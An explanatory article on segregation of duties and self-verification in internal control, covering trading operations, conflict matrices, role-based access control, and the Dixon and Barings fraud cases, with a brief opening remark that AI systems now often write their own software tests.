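# Segregation of duties and self-verification in fraud, rogue trading and AI systems

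## The duties in a trade and why they are divided

Segregation of duties means dividing a task among several people so that no one of them can both commit a wrong and hide it. In a small office, this may mean that the clerk who writes the cheques does not also check the bank statement. A bank that trades in financial markets has separate departments for making trades, recording them, paying for them and checking them. The opposite is self-verification, where whoever did the work also checks it or supplies the evidence that others use to check it. Many large frauds and trading losses grew under self-verification. The most famous case is the British bank Barings, which collapsed in 1995 because of a trader who effectively ran both sides of its Singapore operation, as the Reserve Bank of Australia explained in *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). AI systems that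 write software now often write its tests and report on how the work went, so the question of whether to divide these duties applies to them too.

### The duties and the offices

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US federal government and sets its standards for internal control, meaning the procedures an organisation uses to keep its own work in order. Under GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), managers separate four responsibilities: authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling any assets involved. For trading, it helps to split processing from recording, because making a deal and recording it are different powers. That gives five duties: authorising, executing, recording, custody (physical or legal control of cash or securities) and verifying.

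Banks divide these duties among three groups of staff. The front office decides on and makes trades. The back office confirms, settles and accounts for them. Many banks also have a middle office, which monitors positions, risk and profit and supports the traders' records. The boundaries vary. The US Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998), written for its bank examiners, allows for a back office of one or more departments and notes that some banks have moved part of the back office's work to a middle office. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidelines on exchange traded Interest Rate Futures* require the front and back offices to be functionally and physically separate, with a middle office outside the trading room that monitors risk and tests valuation models.

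### One trade from start to finish

Suppose a bank's trader expects share prices to rise and wants to buy 100 futures contracts on a share index. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. An index future pays out in cash according to how far the index has moved. If the price is 5,000 points and each point is worth $50 per contract, the trader would be taking on exposure to $25 million of shares.

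The trader can make this decision alone only because other people have already given general permission. The board sets written limits on the size of positions, and written rules list the products and trading partners allowed. These documents, written before the trade, are its first record.

Execution comes next. The order goes through a clearing member, a firm that deals directly with the exchange's clearing house, and the exchange matches it with another party's sell order. The clearing house then becomes the seller to the buyer's clearing member and the buyer to the seller's. It guarantees performance on both sides, so, as the Chicago Fed's *Clearing and Settlement of Exchange Traded Derivatives* (2009) points out, buyer and seller rarely need to know who the other is. The exchange and clearing house now hold a record of the trade that nobody at the bank can edit, separate from the trader's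 ticket, which gives the contract, quantity, price and time.

Booking means entering the trade in the bank's own records. The trader sends the ticket to the back office and, in the Federal Reserve's scheme, takes no further part in the processing except to compare daily positions with the back office's independently built records. Back-office staff check the ticket, chase missing details and enter the trade. If the front office has already entered it, they verify the entry. A trader's tickets should run in nearly the same order by serial number as by time stamp, so a ticket out of order may have been written late. Software does much of this work, but the Federal Reserve warns examiners that automation can give management a false sense of security, because a change in the code can introduce errors.

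Someone other than the trader then has to confirm the trade, which means getting its terms directly from the other party. When two banks agree a currency deal by telephone, each back office sends the other a document with the exact terms. In futures trading, the clearing member's statement of trades and positions can serve the same purpose, provided it goes to the back office and not to the trader's desk.

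Money moves as well, and with futures it moves every day. The bank first deposits initial margin, which is collateral against a bad day. Clearing houses generally set it to cover one day's probable price movement with 95% to 99% confidence. If the clearing house reckons that the index future will move by less than 200 points on 99 days out of 100, the deposit on this position comes to 200 × $50 × 100, or $1 million. After that, the clearing house revalues every open contract at least once a day and collects the change in cash from the losers to pay the winners:

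variation margin = (new price − previous price) × value per point × number of contracts

If the price falls from 5,000 to 4,970, the bank owes 30 × $50 × 100, or $150,000. The back office checks the demand and releases the payment. The trader should have no power over the payment, which leaves traces at the clearing member, at the settlement bank and in the accounts of the trader's bank.

Valuation records the same price change in the bank's profit and loss. Traders value their positions throughout the day to track their gains and losses, but the figure that enters the accounts should use prices from a source outside their control. That is easy for this trade because the exchange publishes a closing price, and the margin call provides a second check on it.

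The last routine step is reconciliation, the comparison of two separately made records of the same thing. Somebody who did not enter the trade compares the trader's position sheet with the general ledger (the bank's master set of accounts) and compares the ledger with the clearing member's statement. Any mismatch, called a break, goes into a log for investigation. The cycle repeats each day until the trader sells the contracts or they expire. The back office then takes the position off the books.

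### The argument for separation

Nearly every step in that sequence takes time and adds to the wage bill, and a trusted trader could do most of them faster alone. The argument for dividing them anyway has three premises.

One premise behind dividing duties is that a lasting wrong has to be both committed and concealed. GAO treats this as part of fraud, describing the motive as being to "commit and conceal the misrepresentation". The premise does not fit every crime. A cashier who empties the safe and flees needs no concealment, and only restricting access to the safe would have helped. But it fits trading losses very well, because a trader who hopes to win back lost money must keep both the job and the right to trade while the loss is outstanding.

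Concealment, in turn, requires control of a record or a check. A real loss leaves traces in several places, and to hide it somebody must falsify a trace, destroy it, or stop anyone from comparing it with the others. The Federal Reserve gives its examiners an example. A trader agrees a deal, mails the original confirmation to the other bank and destroys all the copies. When the other bank's confirmation arrives addressed to him, he destroys that too. The bank now has a position that only the trader knows about. When he eventually closes it, he writes a ticket for the old deal and submits it with the ticket for the offsetting one, so that the books show no open position. The scheme depends on the trader being able to open the incoming mail. If an independent department receives the confirmation instead, it finds the hidden deal immediately.

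Some kinds of trade leave better traces than others. A loss on futures takes real cash out of the bank within about a day, and a fictitious trade, which exists only in the firm's records, brings in no cash to match. A tailor-made option that nobody else trades leaves weaker traces because its value depends partly on estimates. A false estimate can hide a loss for a long time without contradicting any published price.

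Dividing duties also assumes that if different people hold the power to commit wrongdoing and the power to conceal it, a wrongdoer must either recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Recruiting is dangerous because the colleague may refuse, report the approach or ask for a share. Accountants call it collusion when people with separated duties cooperate instead of checking each other. Deceiving a colleague is harder than it looks because the wrongdoer must do it again at every check, with a story consistent with the earlier ones.

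Separating duties makes hidden wrongdoing harder to start and to continue, but not impossible. How much harder depends on whether the colleague checks, and on whether there is evidence to check that the wrongdoer has not already handled.

### Error and deceit

The same division of labour also catches honest mistakes. The Federal Reserve says its purpose is to limit fraud and embezzlement and to avoid costly errors, such as contracts that staff record wrongly or forget to record. The division works differently against fraud than against error.

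Dividing duties reduces mistakes because a second person checks the work. Suppose a clerk gets one entry in 100 wrong, and a colleague who checks the entries overlooks one error in ten. If the colleague's oversights are unrelated to which errors the clerk makes, only one entry in 1,000 ends up wrong. But two people who learned the same wrong rule for a product will tend to go wrong on the same trades, and the second check can miss almost all of these correlated errors.

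The calculation does not hold for deceit, because a liar chooses which entries to falsify. A checker who catches nine mistakes out of ten may catch none of the lies if the liar knows which sort of entry the checker passes without reading. It helps if the checker holds a power or a piece of evidence that the liar cannot reach. Letting the worker hand over the documents can therefore make a check worthless against deceit, though it usually does little harm to a check for mistakes.

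### Three forms of self-verification

In the simplest form of self-verification, a trader reconciles his own positions or a bookkeeper checks her own ledger. This catches some mistakes but doesn't catch lies. The arrangement is easy to spot because a list of who does what will show the same name for both the work and the check.

It is harder to notice when a trader controls the record that others check, because the checkers may be separate, honest and busy. John Rusnak traded currencies at Allfirst Bank in Maryland, and the Grand Jury for the District of Maryland, in *United States of America v. John M. Rusnak*, charged him with hiding a loss of about $691 million. By its account, he entered his own trades into the bank's computer systems, and other staff used those entries to calculate his daily profit and loss, his value at risk and his bonus. Value at risk is an estimate of the most the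 bank could reasonably expect to lose on his positions in a bad market. Staff compared it with a limit of $1.75 million, and they compared his profit and loss with a limit that would have stopped his trading for the month after a loss of $200,000. They could do all these calculations correctly and still get misleading results, because false trades in the system lowered both the apparent losses and the apparent risk.

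A person can also undermine a check by supplying the evidence for it, even when someone else keeps the record and the checker actively looks for proof. According to the Grand Jury for the District of Maryland, Rusnak created faxes that appeared to be other banks' confirmations of trades that did not exist, and had them passed to the back office. He also gave staff a spreadsheet of trades that he said he had made after the daily cut-off for the risk calculation. Allfirst's organisation chart would have shown a back office, separate from the traders, that was responsible for confirming trades. The weakness could be found only by checking how each document had arrived. The remedy is for the checker to get evidence directly from a third party, without it passing through the person being checked.

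### How the idea developed

"Control" began as a bookkeeping word. Mepham (1986), in *Accounting control*, traces it to the "counter-roll", a duplicate that medieval officials kept to check the entries on the main roll. The English Exchequer, which collected the king's revenue, used counter-rolls together with notched sticks called tallies, and Richard Fitz Nigel described its procedures in about 1179. The judge Geoffrey Gilbert later described how the work was divided. A payer gave money to a teller, who wrote the sum on a strip of parchment and dropped it down a pipe into another room. There one official cut the sum into a stick, another wrote it on the wood, and a clerk entered it in a book and compared the book with the stick. The officials then split the stick and gave the payer one half. Gilbert wrote that the office that charged people with their debts was separate from the one that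 took their money so that "there may be no Collusion".

Commercial bookkeepers came to call the everyday division of duties "internal check". Several clerks handle a transaction in turn, and each clerk's routine work also checks the previous clerk's, without any special inspection.

Auditors also came to rely on companies' internal checks, because testing every transaction became too expensive as companies grew. Hay (1993), in *Internal control*, traces how professional standards treated these checks. In 1936 the American Institute of Accountants defined "internal check and control" narrowly, as measures to safeguard cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of the bookkeeping. Then the fraud at the drug company McKesson and Robbins exposed flaws in auditing, and in 1948 the Institute's members adopted standards that required a "proper study and evaluation" of internal control.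 A much wider definition in 1949 included efficiency and adherence to management policy. Critics worried that it would increase auditors' legal liability, and in 1958 the profession narrowed auditors' main responsibility back to accounting controls.

Hay repeatedly finds that public criticism tends to widen the definition and auditors' fear of liability tends to narrow it. In 1977 the US Congress wrote the accountants' definition into law, after investigations found that more than 400 companies had made questionable or illegal payments. Ten years later a commission on fraudulent financial reporting noted that some transactions under management's direct control never entered the system of accounting controls, so dividing work among clerks could not guard against them.

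The separation of duties continued into the computer era. *Document and Accounting Controls* (1963), an IBM manual, applied it both inside and outside the data-processing department.

Three years after Barings collapsed, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from different countries, published its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998). The framework gave supervisors a common set of principles for judging a bank's controls, though the Committee conceded that not every bank had yet put all of it into practice. It is still current, and Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024), a copy of the Committee's present standard on internal control and audit, lists it as a reference document.

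## Deciding which duties must not be held by one person

The usual way to divide duties is to list them, mark the pairs that no one person may hold, and assign the duties to people. The last step is to check that the computer system lets each person perform only their assigned duties.

### Drawing up the chart

In *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide* (SoD stands for segregation of duties), Ferroni (2022) applies the method to a company's purchasing. The process starts with someone who requests goods and involves the board, the chief executive, the purchasing department and the accounts payable department, which handles suppliers' bills. Ferroni lists what each of them does, labels every activity as authorising, recording, custody or verification, and places the activities down the side and along the top of a grid. A cross in a cell means the two activities involve different duties, so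 the same person should not perform both on the same asset.

"Asset" here includes documents. The purchasing department approves request forms, which is authorising, and also writes purchase orders, which is recording. Ferroni allows the department to do both because the form and the order are different assets. The greater risk is that only this department sends orders to suppliers, so nobody else would notice a false one. Ferroni suggests that the person who requested the goods should sign each order before it goes out, or that an independent auditor should check the orders.

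The futures trade described earlier needs a smaller grid because the board has already authorised the trading by setting limits. Suppose this leaves four duties for the staff to share: executing, booking, holding assets and reconciling. These make six pairs, and each cell below shows what one person could do with both duties.

| | Booking | Holding assets | Reconciling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing | Leave a trade out of the books, or enter a false one | Pay for a trade that nobody else knows about | Explain away a mismatch caused by a hidden trade |
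| Booking | | Take cash and alter the entry | Overlook or hide booking mistakes |
| Holding assets | | | Take cash and report that the records agree |

To record which duties conflict, it is enough to fill in half of a grid that lists the duties along both sides. Ferroni (2016), in *Implementing Segregation of Duties*, points out that if custody conflicts with authorising, then authorising conflicts with custody, and that no duty conflicts with itself.

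The weakest of the six conflicts is between booking and reconciling. A clerk who does both can hide a mistake, but can steal little without the power to trade or move cash. A bank short of staff might accept that risk.

### Which conflicts matter most

A matrix that marks conflicting duties with crosses gives every conflict the same weight. *A Conceptual Model for Segregation of Duties* (Kobelsky, 2014) ranks the conflicts by sorting tasks into three groups and keeping the groups apart. The first group covers having custody of assets, valuing them, making decisions about them and recording the results. The second covers checking that work by giving the primary authorisation and carrying out the reconciliation, and keeping records of both. The third covers overseeing the checkers by giving a secondary authorisation, reconciling the record of primary authorisations, and authorising the reconciliation.

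In a small company, an accounts clerk might pay suppliers and record the payments. A manager would approve each payment and compare the ledger with the bank statement. The finance director would then check whether the manager had done both.

Kobelsky calls a separation primary if it makes errors detectable, as the split between clerk and manager does. Secondary separations, such as the one between manager and director, help keep the checking consistent. An organisation that cannot afford both should protect the primary ones, because a clerk who checks his own payments can hide all of his errors, while a careless manager may miss some of them.

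The model is more permissive than the usual rule because it lets one person both hold an asset and record it. Many businesses already work this way. In an example from Ferroni's 2016 article, a clerk takes cash payments and enters them into a computer, which is acceptable as long as a second person authorises the work. Kobelsky based the grouping on earlier theory, textbooks and common practice. It is a reasoned account of what makes detection possible and does not measure how much fraud each separation prevents.

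The minimum separation in Kobelsky's model looks weak for a trading desk. If executing a trade counts as making a decision about an asset, a trader could execute trades, book them and hold the cash, provided that someone else did the reconciliation. The safeguard would then depend entirely on that person getting records the trader had not touched. John Rusnak's colleagues at Allfirst did not get such records, which is a good reason for a bank to separate more pairs of duties than the model requires.

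### Counting the people

Once the conflicting duties are listed, graph theory gives the smallest number of people who can do the work. Each duty is a point, and a line joins any two duties that conflict. Each person has a colour, and each duty takes the colour of the person who does it. Nobody holds two conflicting duties if no line joins two points of the same colour. The smallest number of colours that achieves this is the graph's chromatic number, which equals the smallest number of people needed.

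If all six pairs conflict, every point has a line to every other point. No colour can appear twice, so the bank needs four people.

Suppose the bank lets one person both book and reconcile, which removes one line. Executing, booking and holding assets are still all joined to one another, so they need three different colours. Reconciling can share a colour with booking, so a trader, a back-office clerk and a cashier are enough. Under the loosest reading of Kobelsky's primary separations, the only lines left join reconciling to each of the other three duties, so two people are enough, one to reconcile and one to do the rest.

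These numbers are minimums, and a real office needs more people. If four people hold four conflicting duties and one goes on holiday, someone else must take on a second duty, which breaks a rule whoever is chosen. The trader's assistant also counts as a separate person, even if the trader decides her bonus.

Duties can be separated within each transaction rather than by whole job. Suppose two clerks each record invoices and approve them for payment. These duties conflict only when they concern the same invoice, so one clerk can record invoice A and approve invoice B while the other does the reverse. Ferroni accepts this arrangement in a 2016 article. It makes good use of a small staff but requires tracking who did what to each invoice, which software can do more reliably than people working from memory.

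### Building the chart into software

In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on how commercial computer security differs from military security. They suggested that earlier research had concentrated on keeping data secret, as the armed forces wanted, and had neglected keeping it correct, which mattered more to business. Their paper led to a workshop that October, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* recounts. (NIST is the US government's standards institute.)

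Clark and Wilson's model rests on what they called the well-formed transaction, in which users can change important data only by running approved programs that keep it consistent. To move $500 between two accounts, a clerk runs a transfer program that subtracts the sum from one account, adds it to the other and logs the transfer. The clerk cannot simply type in a new balance. The system also holds a list of which users may run which programs on which data, and someone has to certify that this list assigns conflicting duties to different people.

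Someone could still use a program to steal money while keeping the books balanced. Clark and Wilson therefore added the rule that whoever certifies a procedure may not execute it. This stops an employee from approving a payment program that skips the check for an invoice and then using it to pay a friend, because somebody else has to run the program. Ferroni's 2022 guide similarly recommends that software companies should separate the developers who write a program from the operations staff who have custody of the live system.

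Consistent records can be false. If a clerk enters a delivery that never arrived, every program may still process it correctly. Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties to keep the data consistent with the outside world. When different people order goods, record their arrival, record the invoice and authorise the payment, an invented delivery should not match what someone else has entered.

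In this model, people decide who may do what before the work begins. Nash and Poland objected that some businesses separate duties more flexibly. They examined a widely used commercial product that protects financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible separation policy, although it met neither Clark and Wilson's rules nor the US government's criteria for secure computers.

Most large organisations now use role-based access control, in which administrators attach permissions to roles, such as "cashier", and assign people to those roles. Ferraiolo et al. (2001) proposed a standard for it that includes two ways to separate duties.

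Static separation limits which roles a person may hold at all. An administrator specifies a set of roles and a number *n*, and no user may be assigned *n* or more roles from the set. If the set contains the four trading roles and *n* is 2, nobody can hold any two of them, which gives the four-person chart. If *n* is 4, one person could still hold three of the roles, so the rule would be close to useless here. The three-person chart needs two rules, both with *n* set to 2. One covers executing, booking and holding assets, and the other covers executing, holding assets and reconciling. Together they forbid every pair except booking with reconciling.

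Dynamic separation lets a person hold conflicting roles but not use them together. The definition has the same form, except that it limits the roles a user activates in a single session, roughly one period of being logged in. An employee could work as a cashier in the morning and log in again as a supervisor in the afternoon. This makes absences easier to cover, and the powers of each role lapse when the session ends.

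But a limit that applies only within a single session lets an employee request a payment, log out, log back in as an approver and approve the request. To prevent this, the software has to check the history of each item. A clerk may then prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for other vouchers, but may never issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared.

### Permissions that outlast the job

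Even a sound chart goes out of date as people change jobs. An employee who moves from purchasing to accounts payable will ask for the permissions the new job requires, because the work stops without them. Nobody has the same incentive to remove the old ones, and while they remain, the employee can both set up a supplier and pay it. If an administrator later copies that account for a new recruit, the recruit gets the same dangerous combination of permissions without having worked in purchasing.

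The City of College Station's *Audit of Segregation of Duties within ERP Role-Based Access* (2024) examined the software that runs the Texas city's finances and personnel records. The city had installed it in 2015 and had not audited users' privileges since. There were 470 active accounts, and 128 users had at least one pair of conflicting permissions. Administrators usually gave new staff the roles of their predecessor or of someone in a similar position. A compensation analyst in human resources had the budget manager role, and some finance staff could approve their own changes to suppliers' bank details.

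The auditors also found conflicts inside 44 of the roles. A static rule that stops people from holding two conflicting roles cannot prevent these conflicts, because a single role contains both permissions, so somebody has to compare the individual permissions with the chart. In the project behind Ferroni's 2016 article, staff extracted the permissions each person actually had and compared them with the written procedures. A mismatch meant either that someone had too much access or that the procedure was wrong. Ferroni also found that conflicts arise more often when administrators create or change a person's account than when they design the roles. A common cause is a handover, in which an employee temporarily keeps the old role while learning the new one.

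The same thing can happen when an organisation changes its software. The Austin Transit Partnership's *User Roles in Key Systems Audit Report* (2025) covers 60 employees who had 569 roles, an average of more than nine each. The partnership, a public transport body in Texas, had carried over roles from another agency's system without checking whether they suited its own staff. Some people could both change an employee's pay and approve the payroll.

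Someone could exploit a conflict of this kind, but its existence doesn't show that anyone has. Other settings may block one of the two actions. At Austin Transit Partnership, the auditors found that several people generally shared each financial process in practice, but still recommended reviewing access at least once a year and whenever people join, leave or change roles. The list of conflicts also needs upkeep. Groll et al. (2024) interviewed seven managers responsible for separation rules at large companies, then proposed a way of writing rules that includes clear descriptions, so that later maintainers can understand them.

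### One comptroller in Dixon, Illinois

A small organisation may have no chart. Dixon, Illinois, had about 15,700 residents, and Rita Crundwell, its comptroller and treasurer from 1983, handled all its finances. She stole $53,740,394 from the city between 1990 and 2012.

Crundwell began the theft in December 1990 by opening a bank account in the city's name under the initials RSCDA, which stood for a sewer fund that did not exist. She alone controlled the account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* describes how the money reached it. Tax revenue from the state went into a city money market account, and Crundwell moved it from there into a genuine city account called the Capital Development Fund. She then wrote cheques on that account to "Treasurer", signed them as treasurer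 and paid them into the secret account.

On 8 September 2009, for example, she wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city accounts and deposited both in the Capital Development Fund. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 cheque to "Treasurer" and paid it into the secret account. A false invoice made the payment look like the cost of a sewer project that the state had completed. She then moved $225,000 to the account of her horse-breeding business to cover a cheque for a horse.

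She took about $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008. She could move money out of the money market account just by telephoning the bank, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Garry, 2012). Garry, the FBI agent who signed the complaint, found that $3.3 million left the secret account between September 2011 and March 2012, and that only $74,274 of it was spent on city business.

In the colouring exercise, every duty in Dixon had the same colour because Crundwell held them all. She decided on payments, signed the cheques and controlled the accounts. She also controlled the evidence that might have exposed her. She made 159 false invoices to show the city's auditors and told officials that money was short because the state was paying late. She collected the city's post, which included the secret account's statements, and had a relative or colleague set her letters aside when she was away.

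Crundwell's scheme ended when someone else did her job for a few weeks. *Fraud in Dixon Illinois* (Sawayda, 2015) reports that Crundwell normally told a city clerk which accounts to request from the bank. In October 2011, while Crundwell was on leave, the clerk was in a hurry and asked for all of them. She found an unfamiliar statement and took it to the mayor, who reported it to the FBI. The clerk needed a complete list of accounts that had not come from Crundwell, but no special skill in detecting fraud.

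### When there are too few people

Banking duties are easy to divide if an organisation has enough staff. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook*, written for local governments, divides them among four people: one handles cash, one adjusts the accounts, one checks the deposits and one transfers money. Many public bodies cannot spare four people for this. Austin Transit Partnership had five people in finance and three vacant posts, and its auditors noted that finance teams of fewer than 20 often struggle to separate duties properly.

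A smaller organisation can add compensating controls, which are checks that make up for duties it cannot fully separate. Some of these controls give a single duty to someone outside the finance office. For example, a council member or business owner can read the bank statements each month, which the accounting firm Sikich suggests where there is only one finance employee. Sikich also recommends requiring a second approval, from the owner or a board member, for payments above a set amount. By Kobelsky's reasoning, reconciliation is the best duty to give to an outsider, because this separates doing the work from checking it.

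Other compensating controls leave the duties combined but make misuse easier to detect. Atlantic Cape Community College's staff policy, *Segregation of Duties*, lists audit trails, which record who did what, and exception reports, which flag unusual transactions for a manager to review. At Austin Transit Partnership, staff review a list of payroll changes every two weeks, and software posts some accounting entries so that nobody has to type them in.

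Reviews like these usually happen after the event. A fortnightly payroll report may expose a false pay rise, but by then the money may have gone. Insiders can also learn where the thresholds are and stay below them. If payments over $5,000 require a second approval, an insider can take $98,000 without one by making twenty payments of $4,900. IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector* describes a payroll officer in New South Wales, Australia, who altered their own employee record. The resulting payments went unnoticed because they were too small to trigger a check.

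A reviewer also needs complete evidence and enough time to question it. Dixon's mayor worked part-time. If he had read only the statements Crundwell gave him, he would not have seen the secret account, though he might have asked about large cheques to "Treasurer". To find the account, he would have had to ask the bank to list every account in the city's name and send him the statements directly.

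An outside audit does not necessarily add an independent person either. Dixon's finance director told CPA Practice Advisor (2013) that the city's auditors also did its bookkeeping every month and its payroll a couple of times a month. Sawayda notes that one of Crundwell's invoices was dated 31 November, which does not exist. The city's lawyer argued that a call to the state's transport department would have exposed it. Sawayda adds in the auditors' defence that they examined only a sample of documents, and that they said their type of audit did not include extra tests for fraud. Shaw Local's *Dixon to recoup $40 million* (2013) reports that the city recovered that sum in a settlement, including $35.15 million from the audit firm and $3.85 million from the bank.

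Some gaps can be closed with existing staff. At Austin Transit Partnership, one employee both made and approved changes to suppliers' records. The auditors found nothing wrong in a sample of the changes but recommended a second reviewer, and management gave the task to an existing vice president. Dixon had to do more, hiring additional clerks for areas such as payroll and billing and having the post delivered straight to City Hall. Its new finance director also arranged the work so that nobody, including herself, could complete a whole process alone.

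## Keeping booking, settlement and funding away from the trader

A bank with hundreds of staff can be as exposed as Dixon was if one trader has powers that belong outside the front office. There are six main powers, and the index futures trade described earlier shows how each would help someone hide a loss.

### Six powers a trader should not have

Suppose the trader had no permission to buy the 100 contracts. The price falls by 30 points on the first day, and the bank owes $150,000. The trader hopes the price will recover and needs to hide the trade until it does.

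| Power | What the trader could do with it | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts | Put losing trades where nobody reviews them | The back office, after checking who owns the account |
| Entering and amending records | Leave out a trade, or change its price or date | The back office |
| Instructing settlement staff | Have clerks make false entries or destroy statements | A manager outside trading |
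| Answering reconciliation queries | Explain away a mismatch that the trade has caused | Staff who neither made nor entered the trade |
| Requesting funds | Get a loss paid as if it were a client's deposit | The treasury, using positions it has checked |
| Holding securities | Sell the bank's or customers' securities to cover a loss | A separate custody department |

Letting traders amend records is as dangerous as letting them create records, because they can later falsify an entry that was accurate when it was made. Software should therefore keep the original entry and log who changed it. A trader with authority over settlement staff can still control the records by telling clerks what to enter, and this risk is easier to overlook.

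A trader who controls the records can keep the loss out of the accounts, but still needs money to pay the $150,000. Nick Leeson of Barings got most of his money by requesting it from his own group. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, sold bonds that belonged to the bank and its customers.

After the Daiwa losses became public, Ricki Helfer, who chaired the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, gave a US congressional committee a list of controls against unauthorised trading (Helfer, 1995, *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks*). The list starts with separating traders from the staff who account for trades and pay out money. Most of the other controls match the routine steps of the futures trade described earlier.

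### Leeson's two jobs at Barings

The fullest British account of the collapse is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Board, part of the Bank of England, lacked some documents from Singapore, and Leeson declined to cooperate. Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, summarised the Board's findings for Parliament in July 1995 (Hansard, 1995).

Leeson joined Barings Futures Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader, and he also ran the back office. At first, the company only carried out orders for other parts of the Barings group and their clients. In 1993 he began trading on its behalf as well.

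Leeson's authorised strategy was called switching. Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded both in Osaka and on the Singapore exchange, SIMEX, sometimes at slightly different prices. He could buy where the contract was cheaper, sell where it was more expensive, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. An Osaka contract was twice the size of a Singapore one, so if he bought 100 in Osaka he should have sold 200 in Singapore. A fall in the index would then cost Barings money on one exchange and earn about as much on the other.

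Leeson often bought on both exchanges instead. On 24 February 1995, managers believed Barings had sold a net 30,112 Nikkei contracts in Singapore. But it had bought a net 21,928, according to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the Board's report at length. Leeson also sold options without permission. An option seller receives a payment immediately but may owe the buyer far more if the market moves against the seller.

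### The account missing from London's reports

Leeson hid these trades in account 88888, which dated from July 1992. The Singapore office's system listed it as an error account, which temporarily holds trades that staff cannot match straight away. The exchange's system listed it as a client account belonging to Barings in London. *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* (Gleeson, 1995) reported, from a confidential document written for the bank's administrators, that the Singapore staff also believed the account was London's.

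Leeson asked a systems consultant to remove account 88888 from the daily reports that the Singapore office sent electronically to London, and it stayed out of them until the bank collapsed. The office also printed two copies of every customer statement, one for the customer and one for its own files. Leeson told staff to shred the file copy for 88888 and give him the other.

Some information still got through. A separate file that London received for calculating margin included the account, but nobody there analysed it.

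Leeson used 88888 to manufacture profits as well as to hide losses. On 20 January 1995 he had 6,984 Nikkei contracts traded on the exchange floor between 88888, as buyer, and one of the switching accounts, as seller. The price was 18,950. His settlement staff then split the trade into several smaller ones in the office's system and changed the prices, so that the average became 19,019. Each point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the change moved money as follows:

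(19,019 − 18,950) × ¥500 × 6,984 = about ¥240 million

The switching account gained that sum, and 88888 lost it. Barings as a whole gained nothing, because it owned both accounts. Splitting the trade made it look as if Leeson had dealt several times during the day, as a successful arbitrageur would. Similar changes to five trades over four days that month produced a net false profit of ¥2,245 million.

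SIMEX still had the true price, but Leeson was the person who signed off the reconciliation between the exchange's records and the office's own.

Leeson also had to hide the growing deficit in account 88888 whenever accountants were about to look at the books. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a barristers' summary of a later court case, describes how he did it. In 1992 he recorded a payment from London as arriving on 30 September, the end of the accounting period, when it had arrived on 1 October. From February 1993 he had staff make false entries at most month-ends to bring the balance to zero, then reverse them the next day. He also credited the account with payments from selling options, which reduced the visible deficit but increased what Barings might later owe. To hide the deficit at the end of 1994, he invented an option trade and supported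 it with a forged confirmation.

### How London paid for the losses

At first Leeson could fund his losses from within Singapore. SIMEX required his company to collect more margin from its customers than it had to deposit with the exchange, and he used the surplus. By early 1994 the surplus no longer covered his losses, and he began asking Barings' securities company in London for US dollars that he did not link to any particular customer.

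The requests were for round sums. From November 1994, half the money was usually said to be for clients' positions and half for Barings' own. Two different sets of positions would hardly ever need exactly the same margin, let alone day after day. In February 1995 a settlements clerk from London discovered that a clerk in Singapore was making up the two figures to add up to the total required.

People in London had already noticed the pattern. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, later told the Board that it had made him distrust the figures, but that he had blamed poor bookkeeping. A settlements manager recalled joking that they should send somebody's mother to run the Singapore office because Leeson was so busy. Even so, London and the Tokyo office kept sending money to Singapore, $354 million by the end of 1994 and another $835 million in the next two months.

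London could have checked these requests without asking Leeson, because the exchange's formula for calculating margin was available as a computer program. *Not Just One Man* points out that using it would have shown Leeson was asking for far more than the rules required. For the 100 contracts in the earlier example, a trader can justify $1 million of initial margin and $150,000 for the first day's fall. If the trader requests $5 million, the contracts don't account for the other $3.85 million.

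A treasury has little time for such a comparison because the exchange can demand money the same day, and failing to pay is dangerous. It might reasonably pay one surprising request and finish the check that evening. But Barings kept paying for months without matching the money to positions. The total it could not reconcile grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995.

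Managers in London mostly thought that they were lending to clients who had not yet sent their own margin. They could easily have tested this by checking whether the clients repaid the loans. By 24 February London had sent $540 million to cover clients' positions and had recovered only $50 million from them. The Singapore company had only one outside client of its own. The rest were clients of the London and Tokyo offices, so managers could have asked those offices whether their customers were suddenly trading so much. Barings' credit committee never formally considered the loans.

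### The warning and the late attempt to split the job

Barings' internal auditors examined the Singapore office in August 1994 and called Leeson's two roles "an excessive concentration of powers". They warned that he could override the controls, and recommended that he no longer supervise the back office, sign cheques, or sign off the reconciliations with SIMEX and the bank.

Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told the auditors that Leeson would give up these duties immediately. Leeson kept all four, and no senior manager in London checked. Management also decided against a full-time treasury and risk manager for Singapore because there would not be enough work.

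Late in 1994, two of Leeson's superiors in London complained that the answers they got about Singapore's accounts were not detailed enough. A senior colleague wrote a report on the matter, but Hawes said somebody still needed to reconcile the loans to clients. By Gleeson's account, the managers gave that task to Jones and Leeson. They asked another executive to go out and supervise the back office, but he declined.

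In January 1995 SIMEX asked Barings about a margin shortfall of more than $100 million in account 88888. According to Eisenhammer (1995), in *Barings was warned twice about disaster two warnings of disaster*, the SIMEX official in charge of compliance wrote that it was unacceptable for Barings to have no explanation just because Leeson was away. Jones let Leeson draft Barings' reply.

Hawes finally went to Singapore on 6 February. Around the same time, James Bax, who ran the office there, accepted that Leeson should no longer be responsible for settlements, according to administrators' papers reported by Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995) in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*. Leeson was still in charge of settlements when he fled on 23 February.

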